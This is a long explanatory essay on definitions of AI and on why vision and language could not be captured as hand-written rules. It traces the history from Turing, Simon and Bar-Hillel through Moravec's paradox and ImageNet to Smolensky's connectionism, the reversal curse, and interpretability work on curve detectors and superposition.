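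In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester also declared that AGI had arrived, but it used a different definition. That definition requires software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and doesn't mention sight or any other sense. A Google DeepMind definition, as Todd summarises it in *Do we already have AGI?*, requires AGI to perform "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including planning and evaluating its own work. It doesn't list sight either, though much office work involves looking at a screen.

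### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The input can be anything, so software that ranks job applicants from a table of numbers can count as AI.

American federal law has more than one definition of AI. The definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 resembles the European definition but adds that AI systems use their inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments". Almost every program would meet this apparent requirement for perception if reading the numbers in a stream of share prices counts as perceiving a virtual environment.

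A 2018 US defence law gives five alternative descriptions of AI. One covers systems for tasks that require human-like "perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". Because the list uses "or", a system that only plans qualifies. Another description covers systems designed to think or act like people, and another covers systems designed to act rationally, so Congress included both of the main traditions.

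The two jurisdictions may disagree about a traditional chess program, which searches ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give such a program as an example of software outside the Act, partly because it does not learn from data. The same program could plausibly count as a system designed to act rationally under the American law of 2018. Lawmakers write these definitions to decide which products to regulate or fund, so the definitions are weak evidence about what intelligence is, but they do show that AI, in its ordinary legal sense, does not have to see or hear.

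### Above or below a tenth of a second

Herbert Simon and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed about which part of the mind AI researchers should try to reproduce. Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, held that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Hofstadter argued in a technical report, *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation* (1982), that the interesting part happens *below* 100 milliseconds. He later published the essay as "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream", a reference to the mathematician George Boole's attempt to reduce the laws of thought to algebra.

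Simon's position suited his methods. He and Allen Newell asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Each step took a second or more, and people could put it into words. Their theory treated recognising a symbol as a single step, which they did not have to break down further.

But Simon's own research on chess suggests that recognition is far from trivial. In 1973, he and William Chase showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could rebuild most of it from memory, but did little better than a beginner when the pieces were placed randomly. Simon concluded that masters recognise tens of thousands of familiar patterns. Masters could not list these patterns, which means that much of what separates them from beginners happens in the part of cognition that Simon considered uninteresting.

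Hofstadter thought the real problem lay there. People recognise the letter A in thousands of typefaces, including ones they have never seen, and he thought explaining this was central to AI. He also wrote a program called Jumbo, which assembled jumbled letters into word-like strings using many small processes that ran in a partly random order. He was imitating how letters seem to regroup by themselves in the head of someone solving an anagram. He believed AI would not reach human intelligence until researchers built it up from such small processes.

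The speed of nerve cells gives some support to the idea that recognition differs from step-by-step reasoning. If a nerve cell takes about 5 milliseconds to respond to the one before it, a chain of cells has time for only 20 steps in a tenth of a second. That is too few to recognise a face unless the brain does an enormous number of things at each step. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used a similar calculation in 1982 to argue for models in which many simple units work at once.

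The evidence so far favors Hofstadter's view of what was difficult, since programs solved logic problems decades before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog. Simon's view has partly revived, however, because language models became much better at mathematics when developers trained them to write out intermediate steps before answering. Those steps are in words, like the steps Simon's volunteers spoke aloud, though a network produces each word through processing that no programmer wrote.

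Of the views discussed here, Hofstadter's most strongly supports the claim that AI needs the kind of processing people cannot report. But he was talking about intelligence like ours. Someone who defines AI by its success at goals can agree with everything he wrote about people and still deny that machines have to work the same way.

### Helen Keller, a chess champion and a theorem prover

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game requires language but not sight. Turing thought the brain probably used most of its storage for visual impressions, so he expected a billion binary digits to be enough for a machine to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man".

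Turing also suggested teaching a machine as one would teach a child. He admitted that the machine might have no legs or eyes, but did not think this mattered much. He wrote that the example of Helen Keller shows education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her language by spelling words into her hand, and Keller later earned a university degree and wrote roughly a dozen books.

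Keller's case is a good argument that intelligence requires neither sight nor hearing. It also creates a problem for the scoring in *A Definition of AGI*. Keller was a well-educated adult, but she would have lost at least 28 of the 100 points unless the examiners replaced the pictures and sounds with something she could touch. Her case does not show that a mind can do without senses altogether, because she could still feel, smell and move around, and she learned the word "water" as water ran over her hand.

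Language is not always necessary either. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. The study shows that an adult can go on reasoning after losing most of his grammar. It does not show that anyone could learn arithmetic without language, because all three men had learned language before their injuries.

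A text-only language model is in some ways an extreme version of Keller's case, since it has no senses and learns about colours only from what people have written. Such a system can still do well at Turing's game. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a model at the same time. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game satisfactorily.

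Older programs are counterexamples to the claim that AI needs either perception or language. Keller, the men with aphasia and the text-only model are not, because each had at least one of the two. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, received moves as coordinates typed in by an operator, and another person could have moved its pieces without anyone speaking. The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote in the mid-1950s, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It worked with logical formulas, whose grammar fits on a page. If using such formulas counts as using language, then every calculator uses language too.

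It is much more reasonable to say that neither program was *general* intelligence than to say that neither was AI. Yet anyone who insists that AI needs perception or a human language has to exclude both programs. It would be odd to exclude the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon brought to the Dartmouth workshop itself.

These two programs are also counterexamples to the claim that AI needs unreportable processing, because programmers wrote their rules and could trace each step. None of the definitions requires such processing. *A Definition of AGI* comes closest, since it requires tasks such as recognising faces, which people do without being able to say how. But a machine that recognised faces by rules anyone could read would still get full marks. If AGI must see, it follows that AGI must contain processing nobody can spell out only if nobody can write rules for seeing.

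Systems that don't see or speak can also rely on unconscious processes. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. It receives the board as a grid of numbers and uses no human language, but it evaluates positions with a neural network whose weights nobody chose. Deep Blue also plays chess, but only AlphaZero raises the problem of working out what its evaluation means.

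Turing expected this of machines that learn. Their teacher, he wrote, would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them, though still able to predict their behaviour to some extent. He did not make this ignorance part of what it means to think. He preferred teaching to programming because it looked quicker. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so a billion digits would take sixty people about fifty years:

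60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

and that, he added, was if nothing went into the wastepaper basket.

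## Why could vision and language not be programmed as explicit rules?

When Turing estimated that the programming would take sixty people fifty years, he assumed they would know what to write. Programmers did know this for logic and chess. In vision, they could write the first step without much trouble but ran into difficulty at the second.

### From pixels to objects

Suppose a camera looks at a grey box on a white table, with a lamp to the left. The table reflects 80% of the light that falls on it and the box reflects 40%. To the right of the box is its shadow, where the table receives only half as much light. If full light is 100 units, the camera records about 80 for the lit table, 40 for the box and 50 × 0.8 = 40 for the table in shadow. This is a small piece of the picture, three pixels high and eight wide, with the slight random errors that any camera makes:

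| Table | Table | Box | Box | Shadow | Shadow | Table | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 40 | 41 | 40 | 39 | 80 | 79 |
| 79 | 80 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 81 | 80 |
| 81 | 79 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 40 | 79 | 81 |

An edge is a place where the brightness changes sharply. A simple edge filter adds up the three pixels in each column and subtracts the total for the column to its left. The totals are 240, 240, 120, 121, 121, 119, 240 and 240, so the differences are

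0, −120, +1, 0, −2, +121, 0

If the program ignores differences smaller than 30, two edges remain. The −120 marks the left side of the box, and the +121 marks the end of the shadow, which is not the edge of any object. The right side of the box gives a difference of 0, so a program that treats whatever lies between two edges as an object will report one object, twice as wide as the box. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the camera's random errors would count as edges before the side of the box did.

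The box and the shadow send the same light to the camera, so no calculation on these 24 numbers, by this filter or any other, could separate them. A person looking at the whole scene can tell them apart because her visual system allows for shadows, as it does with Adelson's checkerboard. Other objects and surface patterns cause problems too. A pencil lying across the front of the box would split its image into two regions, and the program would need a reason to treat them as one object. A printed label would add dozens of edges inside a single object.

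In July 1966 the mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a group of summer workers to write programs to deal with all this. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned for them to spend July on non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces, against a plain background. In August they would move on to cigarette packets with writing on them, then tools and cups. The final goal was a system that named the objects.

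People in the field often say that MIT expected to solve vision in one summer. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, remembers Minsky telling a class that the group had not been so naive, and the stated goal in the memo was only "a significant part of a visual system". Even so, the plan to have the system work on objects such as cups by the end of August was optimistic.

Three years later, Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, described a chain of programs that could identify wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks in a camera picture. Finding the edges was still a problem. In a scene of three dull white cubes under a lamp, the brightness changed at the cubes' outer edges, but also at a highlight, a reflection of one cube in another, a crack between two cubes, shadow boundaries and a spot of dirt.

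They thought most earlier attempts had failed because they worked in fixed stages: clean up the picture, sharpen its features, extract the edges, group them into objects, and identify the objects. Mistakes in each stage carry over to the next. If each of the five stages were right 90% of the time, the whole chain would be right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A program often can't tell whether something is an edge until it has partly identified the object.

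Their remedy was to let guesses about objects guide the search for edges. A program testing the guess that an object is a rectangular block can look for a faint line where the missing side should be, which is far easier than finding the line without a guess. It would still find no line in the grid above, though the top of the box might show how wide the box is. But somebody has to supply the knowledge behind the guesses. A little geometry is enough for blocks, whereas Minsky and Papert pointed out that for an ordinary room, a program even needs information about what a picture frame means.

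### The box was in the pen

Language researchers ran into the same need for knowledge. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The system had a vocabulary of just 250 words and six grammar rules, according to Hutchins (2004) in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The professor in charge nevertheless predicted that machine translation might be achieved in several important fields within three to five years.

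The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, came to think that computers would not translate well without human help. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he described a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and French has a different word for each, so a translator has to choose. Grammar does not help, since both are nouns. Checking which words are nearby is not enough either, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but the pen is a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second.

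Readers work out which pen is meant by knowing how big things are. A programmer could write a rule for this, saying that if A is in B, choose the meaning that makes B bigger than A. If a toy box is 40 centimetres long, a writing pen 14 and a playpen 100, the rule correctly picks the playpen. But in "The spring was in the pen", a metal spring 3 centimetres long would fit into either, so the rule doesn't determine which is meant. A reader who has taken a ballpoint apart will think of the writing pen at once. The programmer has to add a fact about ballpoints, and then another fact for the next sentence. Bar-Hillel expected any such repair to run into this problem.

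When he put the argument to his colleagues, they usually suggested giving the machine the facts it lacked. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many things. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. This is not his best argument, because a computer can easily work out that eight is less than nine. Specifying which of its facts a program should use for a given sentence is much harder.

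The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build something like the encyclopedia. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 and employed people who, over decades, entered millions of common-sense facts and rules by hand. Cyc had some specialised uses but never led to a program that could read ordinary text the way people do. This doesn't prove that the job is impossible, but few projects have tested hand-written knowledge for so long.

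ALPAC (1966), a report by a committee advising the US government, found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none was about to. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. People reading uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people reading human translations.

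Many of the errors were of Bar-Hillel's kind. ALPAC printed several machines' versions of a Russian article on space biology. One listed "onion/bow" among the plants whose seeds had gone into space, because the Russian word means both. It also translated the Russian for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics." According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

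### Three things that programs lacked

Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge explains why programmers could not simply ask people how they see or read, but not why they could not work out the rules by studying people from the outside. Dreyfus tried to explain the latter in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that people process information in three ways that programs of the time left out.

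One process Dreyfus described was *fringe consciousness*, in which a person responds to cues without considering each one separately. His example was a chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then starts to work through possible moves. Players seem to consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he is unlikely to have found the rook by checking one possibility after another. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board made that area look interesting. If the player had instead been searching unconsciously, it is unclear why he would switch to a slow, conscious search after finding the rook. One possible answer is that the brain uses a fast, rough method to find candidates and a slow, careful one to check them. Dreyfus agreed that the two processes differ, but denied that both could be searches through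 a list.

People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Dreyfus had good evidence here from what the programmers had done. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic puzzles by ignoring minor details, but they had already sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus took that sorting to be the insight the program was supposed to explain.

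Finally, people *tolerate ambiguity*. "Stand near me" might mean a few centimetres to a child in a crowd and a mile to a fellow physicist at a weapons laboratory. Listeners make the phrase only as precise as the situation requires, but a program of the 1960s needed a definition of "near".

Dreyfus described the weaknesses of rule-based programs well, but he wrongly concluded that progress would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort". Today's translation systems run on digital computers, and they learn. Dreyfus did not expect learning to solve the problem, because learning a language seemed to require the same three abilities. Bar-Hillel, whom he quotes, came closer. He doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense".

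### Was Moravec right about what is hard?

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky remarked that people are generally least aware of what their minds do best. This helps to explain why early researchers expected vision to be easy. Seeing a cup, unlike proving a theorem, took no effort that they could notice.

Two years later, in his book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been improving their senses and movements for up to a billion years, but abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec argued that reasoning seems hard only because people are still bad at it. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on knowledge that is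 much older and usually unconscious.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

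Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. Across all 400, a task that is hard for people is equally likely to be easy or hard for machines. But if researchers discuss only the last two groups, every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and the paradox looks like a law even though it comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

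This is a strong objection to using the paradox for forecasts. It is a weaker objection to the historical account, because researchers did set out to program vision and were surprised by how badly it went.

Narayanan also argues that the reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as the planner STRIPS from around 1970, worked in small artificial worlds with complete rules but broke down in real ones, where reasoning needs common sense. If so, whether hand-written rules work may depend on how closed the task is, not on whether people do it consciously. A lawyer deciding whether someone acted "reasonably" deliberates at length and can give reasons, but turning those reasons into a program that handles the next case would be very hard.

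An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, accepts the paradox but finds the evolutionary explanation inadequate, because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The essay therefore proposes that a skill should be hard to reproduce if it is old and if being better at it also greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce. It suggests that such skills look easy because evolution has left nearly everyone about equally good at them, and people tend to judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest.

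The same essay argues that the genome is too small to encode a billion years of visual experience in the brain's connections, which counts against part of Moravec's story. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing the strength of each in a single byte would take 100,000 gigabytes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte. So at most, evolution produced a brain that is good at learning to see. If this is right, the genome never contained a complete set of rules for vision that anyone could copy.

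The amended explanation still does not fit everything. A skill's evolutionary age may help predict how hard it is to learn, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can write down its rules. Rules failed for both vision and language, although language is hundreds of millions of years younger. Epoch thinks fluent chatbots came before capable robots because language is a new skill. But once machines could learn, they became good at naming objects in photographs several years before they could hold a conversation.

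### Learning from examples

Around 1960, the pattern recognition researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser wrote, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, that a machine could get an adequate set of features only from a human programmer. They called discovering new features the most important kind of learning and said that no program could yet do it.

For the next fifty years, most vision systems combined learning with features that people designed. For instance, a researcher would decide how to summarise the edges in each patch of a picture, and a program would then learn which summaries went with which objects.

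A 2012 competition showed how much hand-designed features limited vision systems. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and the systems then had to label new ones. A system could make five guesses for each photograph, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that learned its own features. Its error rate was 15.3%, while the next best team, which relied on hand-designed features, had 26.2%. By 2015 the best networks made errors on less than 4% of the photographs, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task.

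Like the hand-written filter, AlexNet starts by computing weighted sums over small patches of pixels, and many of the filters it learned also respond to edges. The large difference is in the later steps, where AlexNet uses more layers of learned weights instead of rules for grouping edges into objects. The whole network has about 60 million weights.

Narayanan notes that researchers had most of the ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but had to wait for graphics processors that could do the calculations fast enough. Moravec had therefore observed how hard it was to write rules for vision, or for the computers of his day to learn it, and he took this to show how hard vision was for machines in general.

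Language processing also moved from explicit rules to learning from data, but in more steps. Around 1990, researchers at IBM used a program to estimate which words tend to translate which, based on the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Neural networks replaced such methods in the 2010s, and language models followed. Nobody programs the size of a playpen into a language model, but a model that has captured something about toys, toddlers and playpens, in whatever form, will predict the next word better than one that has not.

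In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences much like Bar-Hillel's. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019 the best language models got about 90% of these questions right. The researchers who reported that score warned that models can answer some of them from associations between words, without understanding size. Either way, for sentences of this type, the models did what Bar-Hillel had said no imaginable program could do.

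### What learned systems still fail to see

Models that learn from data still fail at some visual tasks that young children can do. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text on 388 questions of 22 kinds, which young children can answer with little or no use of language. Adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, less than six-year-olds scored. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists other scores, including 34.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

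The models did worst on some of the simplest tasks. When they had to count blocks in a picture of a three-dimensional stack, the best model was right 20.5% of the time, while people made no mistakes. When they had to follow a line that crosses other lines, Gemini scored 83.3% and most of the other models scored zero. *BabyVision* suggests that having to answer in words may be part of the problem, since a person would naturally trace the line with a finger. The paper therefore includes a second version in which models answer by drawing.

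Those results date from January 2026, and the companies have since released stronger models. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests how well a system can draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs of the inside, using 50 flats. Random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result. This is a different task, and hard for people too, so it doesn't show that the newer models can count blocks. But the gaps found in January may have closed since, or may close later.

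### Edge filters and AlphaZero

People can write down some unconscious processes as rules. This contradicts the third step of the argument, that machines have to learn such processes because nobody can write rules for them. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Nobody is aware of such cells working in their own brain, but the filter above does a simple version of the same job with one subtraction per pair of columns, and anyone can check every step. Scientists learned about this process by studying brains from the outside, as Fenstermacher suggested they might in his objection.

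Engineers failed to write rules for the whole process of recognizing a cup from pixels, or of working out from the words which kind of pen a sentence means. The support for the third step is therefore historical. Capable people worked for several decades in both fields and ran into the same need for open-ended knowledge. This is good evidence that the rules can't be written in practice, though it doesn't prove that they don't exist.

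Comparing a few systems also helps to show where the opacity comes from:

| | People wrote the rules | A network learned from examples or practice |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the task without knowing how** | Edge filter: readable | AlexNet: opaque |
| **People do the task deliberately** | Logic Theorist: readable | AlphaZero: opaque |

Both learned systems are opaque and both hand-written ones are readable, so the opacity does not come from the unconscious nature of the task. If it did, the edge filter would be harder to understand than AlphaZero.

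AlphaZero is an imperfect example because chess is only partly deliberate. Dreyfus's player noticed the rook before he began to reason, and AlphaZero is divided similarly. It searches through possible moves using a procedure that its programmers wrote and can read, while an opaque network guides the search towards certain moves and evaluates the resulting positions. The network makes the search so selective that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Arguably, the network has taken over only the part of chess that masters cannot explain. The system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube, which Kambhampati complained about, avoids this problem. People can solve the cube by following written instructions from start to finish, but a network that learns to do it still ends up as a mass of weights.

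The opacity comes from learning. Programmers rely on learning partly because people see and speak unconsciously, which leaves them without explicit rules to write into a program. Programmers may also choose learning because it works better, even when they have rules. The programmers of the chess engine Stockfish had a formula for judging positions that any of them could read and change, and it was already good enough to beat every human player. In 2020 they added a neural network because it judged positions better, and they later removed the formula.

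## How do neural networks represent what they see and read, and how much can be decoded?

Smolensky's theory of subsymbolic systems gives a reason why a network like Stockfish's would be much harder to interpret than the formula it replaced. The theory was about connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units, and Smolensky published it when such networks were small enough to draw in a diagram.

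### Two processors

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) divides human thinking between two processors. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows instructions one at a time, as a learner driver does when she tells herself to press the clutch, select first gear and let the clutch up slowly. People can write such rules down, teach them and check whether someone followed them. The *intuitive processor* handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's feel for a problem. As the learner practises, changing gear passes from the rule interpreter to the intuitive processor.

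Most AI researchers had assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, only unconsciously. Smolensky rejected this, partly because programs built on that assumption were brittle and experts' knowledge was hard to put into rules. He proposed that the state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and its knowledge lies in the weights between units. A concept is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky returned to the theory in *Cognition* in 2012, using coffee as an example. Changing the numbers in the pattern for coffee can turn it into the pattern for a scone, but no single number stands for coffee, scones or cream.

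From this he concluded that an exact and complete description of the intuitive processor is practical only at the level of the units. Any description in everyday concepts will leave something out, stay vague or be slightly wrong. He compared the two levels to quantum mechanics and Newton's laws. Newton's laws are not exactly true, but they follow approximately from quantum mechanics for large, slow objects, and engineers need them. On this view, saying that a network recognised a cup by its handle may be a good explanation, but we should expect the network to do some things that the explanation does not cover.

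In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich thought this conceded too much. He recalled that chemists once explained heat as the flow of a fluid called caloric. When a more accurate theory replaced theirs, they concluded that caloric did not exist, and Stich thought scientists would conclude the same about mental symbols. Smolensky replied that physicists had given up the fluid but kept the laws of heat, which the new theory explained and refined. Similarly, any label that researchers now attach to part of a network may be a good approximation of what that part does, or it may name something that doesn't exist.

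### Does John love Mary, or Mary John?

The best-known objection came in the same year from Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is expected if thoughts are built from symbols, as sentences are built from words, because the second thought uses the same parts in different places. But someone could build a network that can represent one of these thoughts but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind works with structured symbols, and that networks could at most describe how the brain carries out the symbolic processing.

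If a network represents a sentence by adding its words' patterns together, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same representation. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky proposed giving each role in the sentence, such as subject or object, its own pattern. The network multiplies each word's pattern by the pattern for its role before adding the results, so the two sentences get different representations.

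Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number in "John" by each number in "subject" gives

0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6

and doing the same for Mary as object gives

2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6

The sum of the two lists is 3, −1, 2, 1. For "Mary loves John", the same procedure gives 2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4, so the two sentences no longer look alike. To find the subject of the first sentence, one multiplies each pair of numbers by the subject pattern and adds:

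(3 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.8) = 1
(2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The object pattern recovers (3, 1), which is Mary. This works perfectly because the two role patterns are at right angles. If there are more roles than the units can keep at right angles, the answers get gradually worse.

*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents a dilemma for network theories. A theory that cannot explain why people who can think one thought can also think related ones is inadequate, and one that explains this by building symbols out of units is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still held that Smolensky's solution failed because the parts of a representation are not really present in it, an objection he first made with McLaughlin in 1990. The word "John" is physically present in a written sentence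 and so can cause things to happen, whereas the list 3, −1, 2, 1 contains only numbers from which somebody could calculate "John".

That seems too strict. The calculation that recovers John is a weighted sum, which is what the next layer of a network computes, so the rest of the network can respond to John too. Fodor was more convincing when he said that nothing forces a network to use such a scheme. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a large set of celebrities and their parents. It answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but when the question gave the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. The model could easily reverse a relation when the fact was in its prompt. Presumably its training text stated these facts mostly in one direction, and learning them that way did not automatically teach it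 the reverse.

### The butler's pantry

A 1986 neural network that Smolensky helped build identified rooms from their contents, such as whether they had a stove. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), John McCarthy asked how it could learn that the butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. Its inputs described only one room at a time, so adding this fact might have required its builders to start again with a new network. McCarthy wanted *elaboration tolerance*, the ability to extend a system to cover something new without rebuilding it.

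His second example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting about 20,000 weights. An English speaker who hears that Q stands for "ch" and X for "sh" in romanised Chinese can use this at once when she reads a Chinese name aloud. She clearly does not do this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections in her brain.

Smolensky accepted much of this. He admitted that researchers had to scrap a network if the task grew even a little. He thought networks could in principle represent relations between rooms, because an input can stand for a thing together with its role, as in the sentence about John and Mary. He suggested that the reader stores the new rules for Q and X in her conscious rule interpreter. When she meets an unfamiliar spelling, her intuitive processor takes longer to respond, which gives the slower rule interpreter time to act. He predicted that people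 would make many more mistakes if the rule were to pronounce T as D and K as G, because a practised reader would have said the usual sound before she could apply it. But this explanation requires a network that can learn a rule after being given it once, and he did not know whether his proposal for building one would work. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), McCarthy wrote that connectionism had still not addressed its lack of elaboration tolerance.

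Language models have since met the challenge in a way that neither man described. A user can type in the rule about Q and X, and the model will apply it in its next sentence without any change to its weights. The network processes the rule along with the rest of its input, and loses it once the text is removed. Changing what a network has stored in its weights is still much harder than adding a line to a list of facts.

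### Reading the weights of a curve detector

Smolensky hoped that researchers would analyse the representations that networks learn. Some of the most thorough work on this concerns InceptionV1, a network that Google trained in 2014 to name the objects in photographs. Between 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, studied ten of its units that seemed to respond to curves.

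The researchers first generated an image that excites each unit as strongly as possible, and each image was full of curves at one angle. Then they sorted hundreds of photographs by hand and found that strong responses nearly always came from curves, such as the edge of a wheel or a bent twig. They also drew curves and rotated them. As a curve turned away from the angle a unit responded to most strongly, that unit's response fell and the response of the unit for the next angle rose, so together the ten units covered every angle.

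None of this explained how the units detect curves, so the researchers turned to the weights. Units in earlier layers respond to short lines at various angles. A curve detector has positive weights for the lines that would lie along its curve at each place, and negative weights for lines that slope the wrong way. Take a simplified detector for an arch, which looks at three places: left, top and right. An arch rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right. Give each line that fits a weight of +1, each line with the opposite slope a weight of −1 and level lines at the sides a weight of 0, and subtract 1 from the total:

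| Picture | Left | Top | Right | Total after subtracting 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Straight level line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The real detectors use far more lines and places, but the principle is the same. As a final check, the researchers used what they had learned to write the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

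The work on curve circuits is among the best results in interpretability. It shows that a network can learn, without being instructed to, something that people can read, criticise and rebuild. It also gives an idea of the labour involved, since these circuits contain roughly 50,000 of the about 7 million weights in InceptionV1, or less than 1%. Curves are also an easy case, because people already have a word for them.

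Other units in the same network respond to more than one kind of thing. The team found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The network is probably using this unit for several unrelated purposes, although a person can invent a reason why these things belong together.

### Three features in two numbers

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own unit, as curves do in InceptionV1. But a network may have far more useful features to represent than it has units. It can then store them in *superposition*, where each feature has a direction in the network's activation space and the directions overlap.

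Imagine a layer with only two units that has to represent three features: cats, cars and clocks. Each activation is a pair of numbers, which one can draw as a point on a sheet of paper. The network can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with 120 degrees between each arrow and the next:

- Cat: (1, 0)
- Car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Clock: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a picture contains only a cat, the activation is (1, 0). A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the results. This gives 1 for the cat and −0.5 for both the car and the clock. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which here leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

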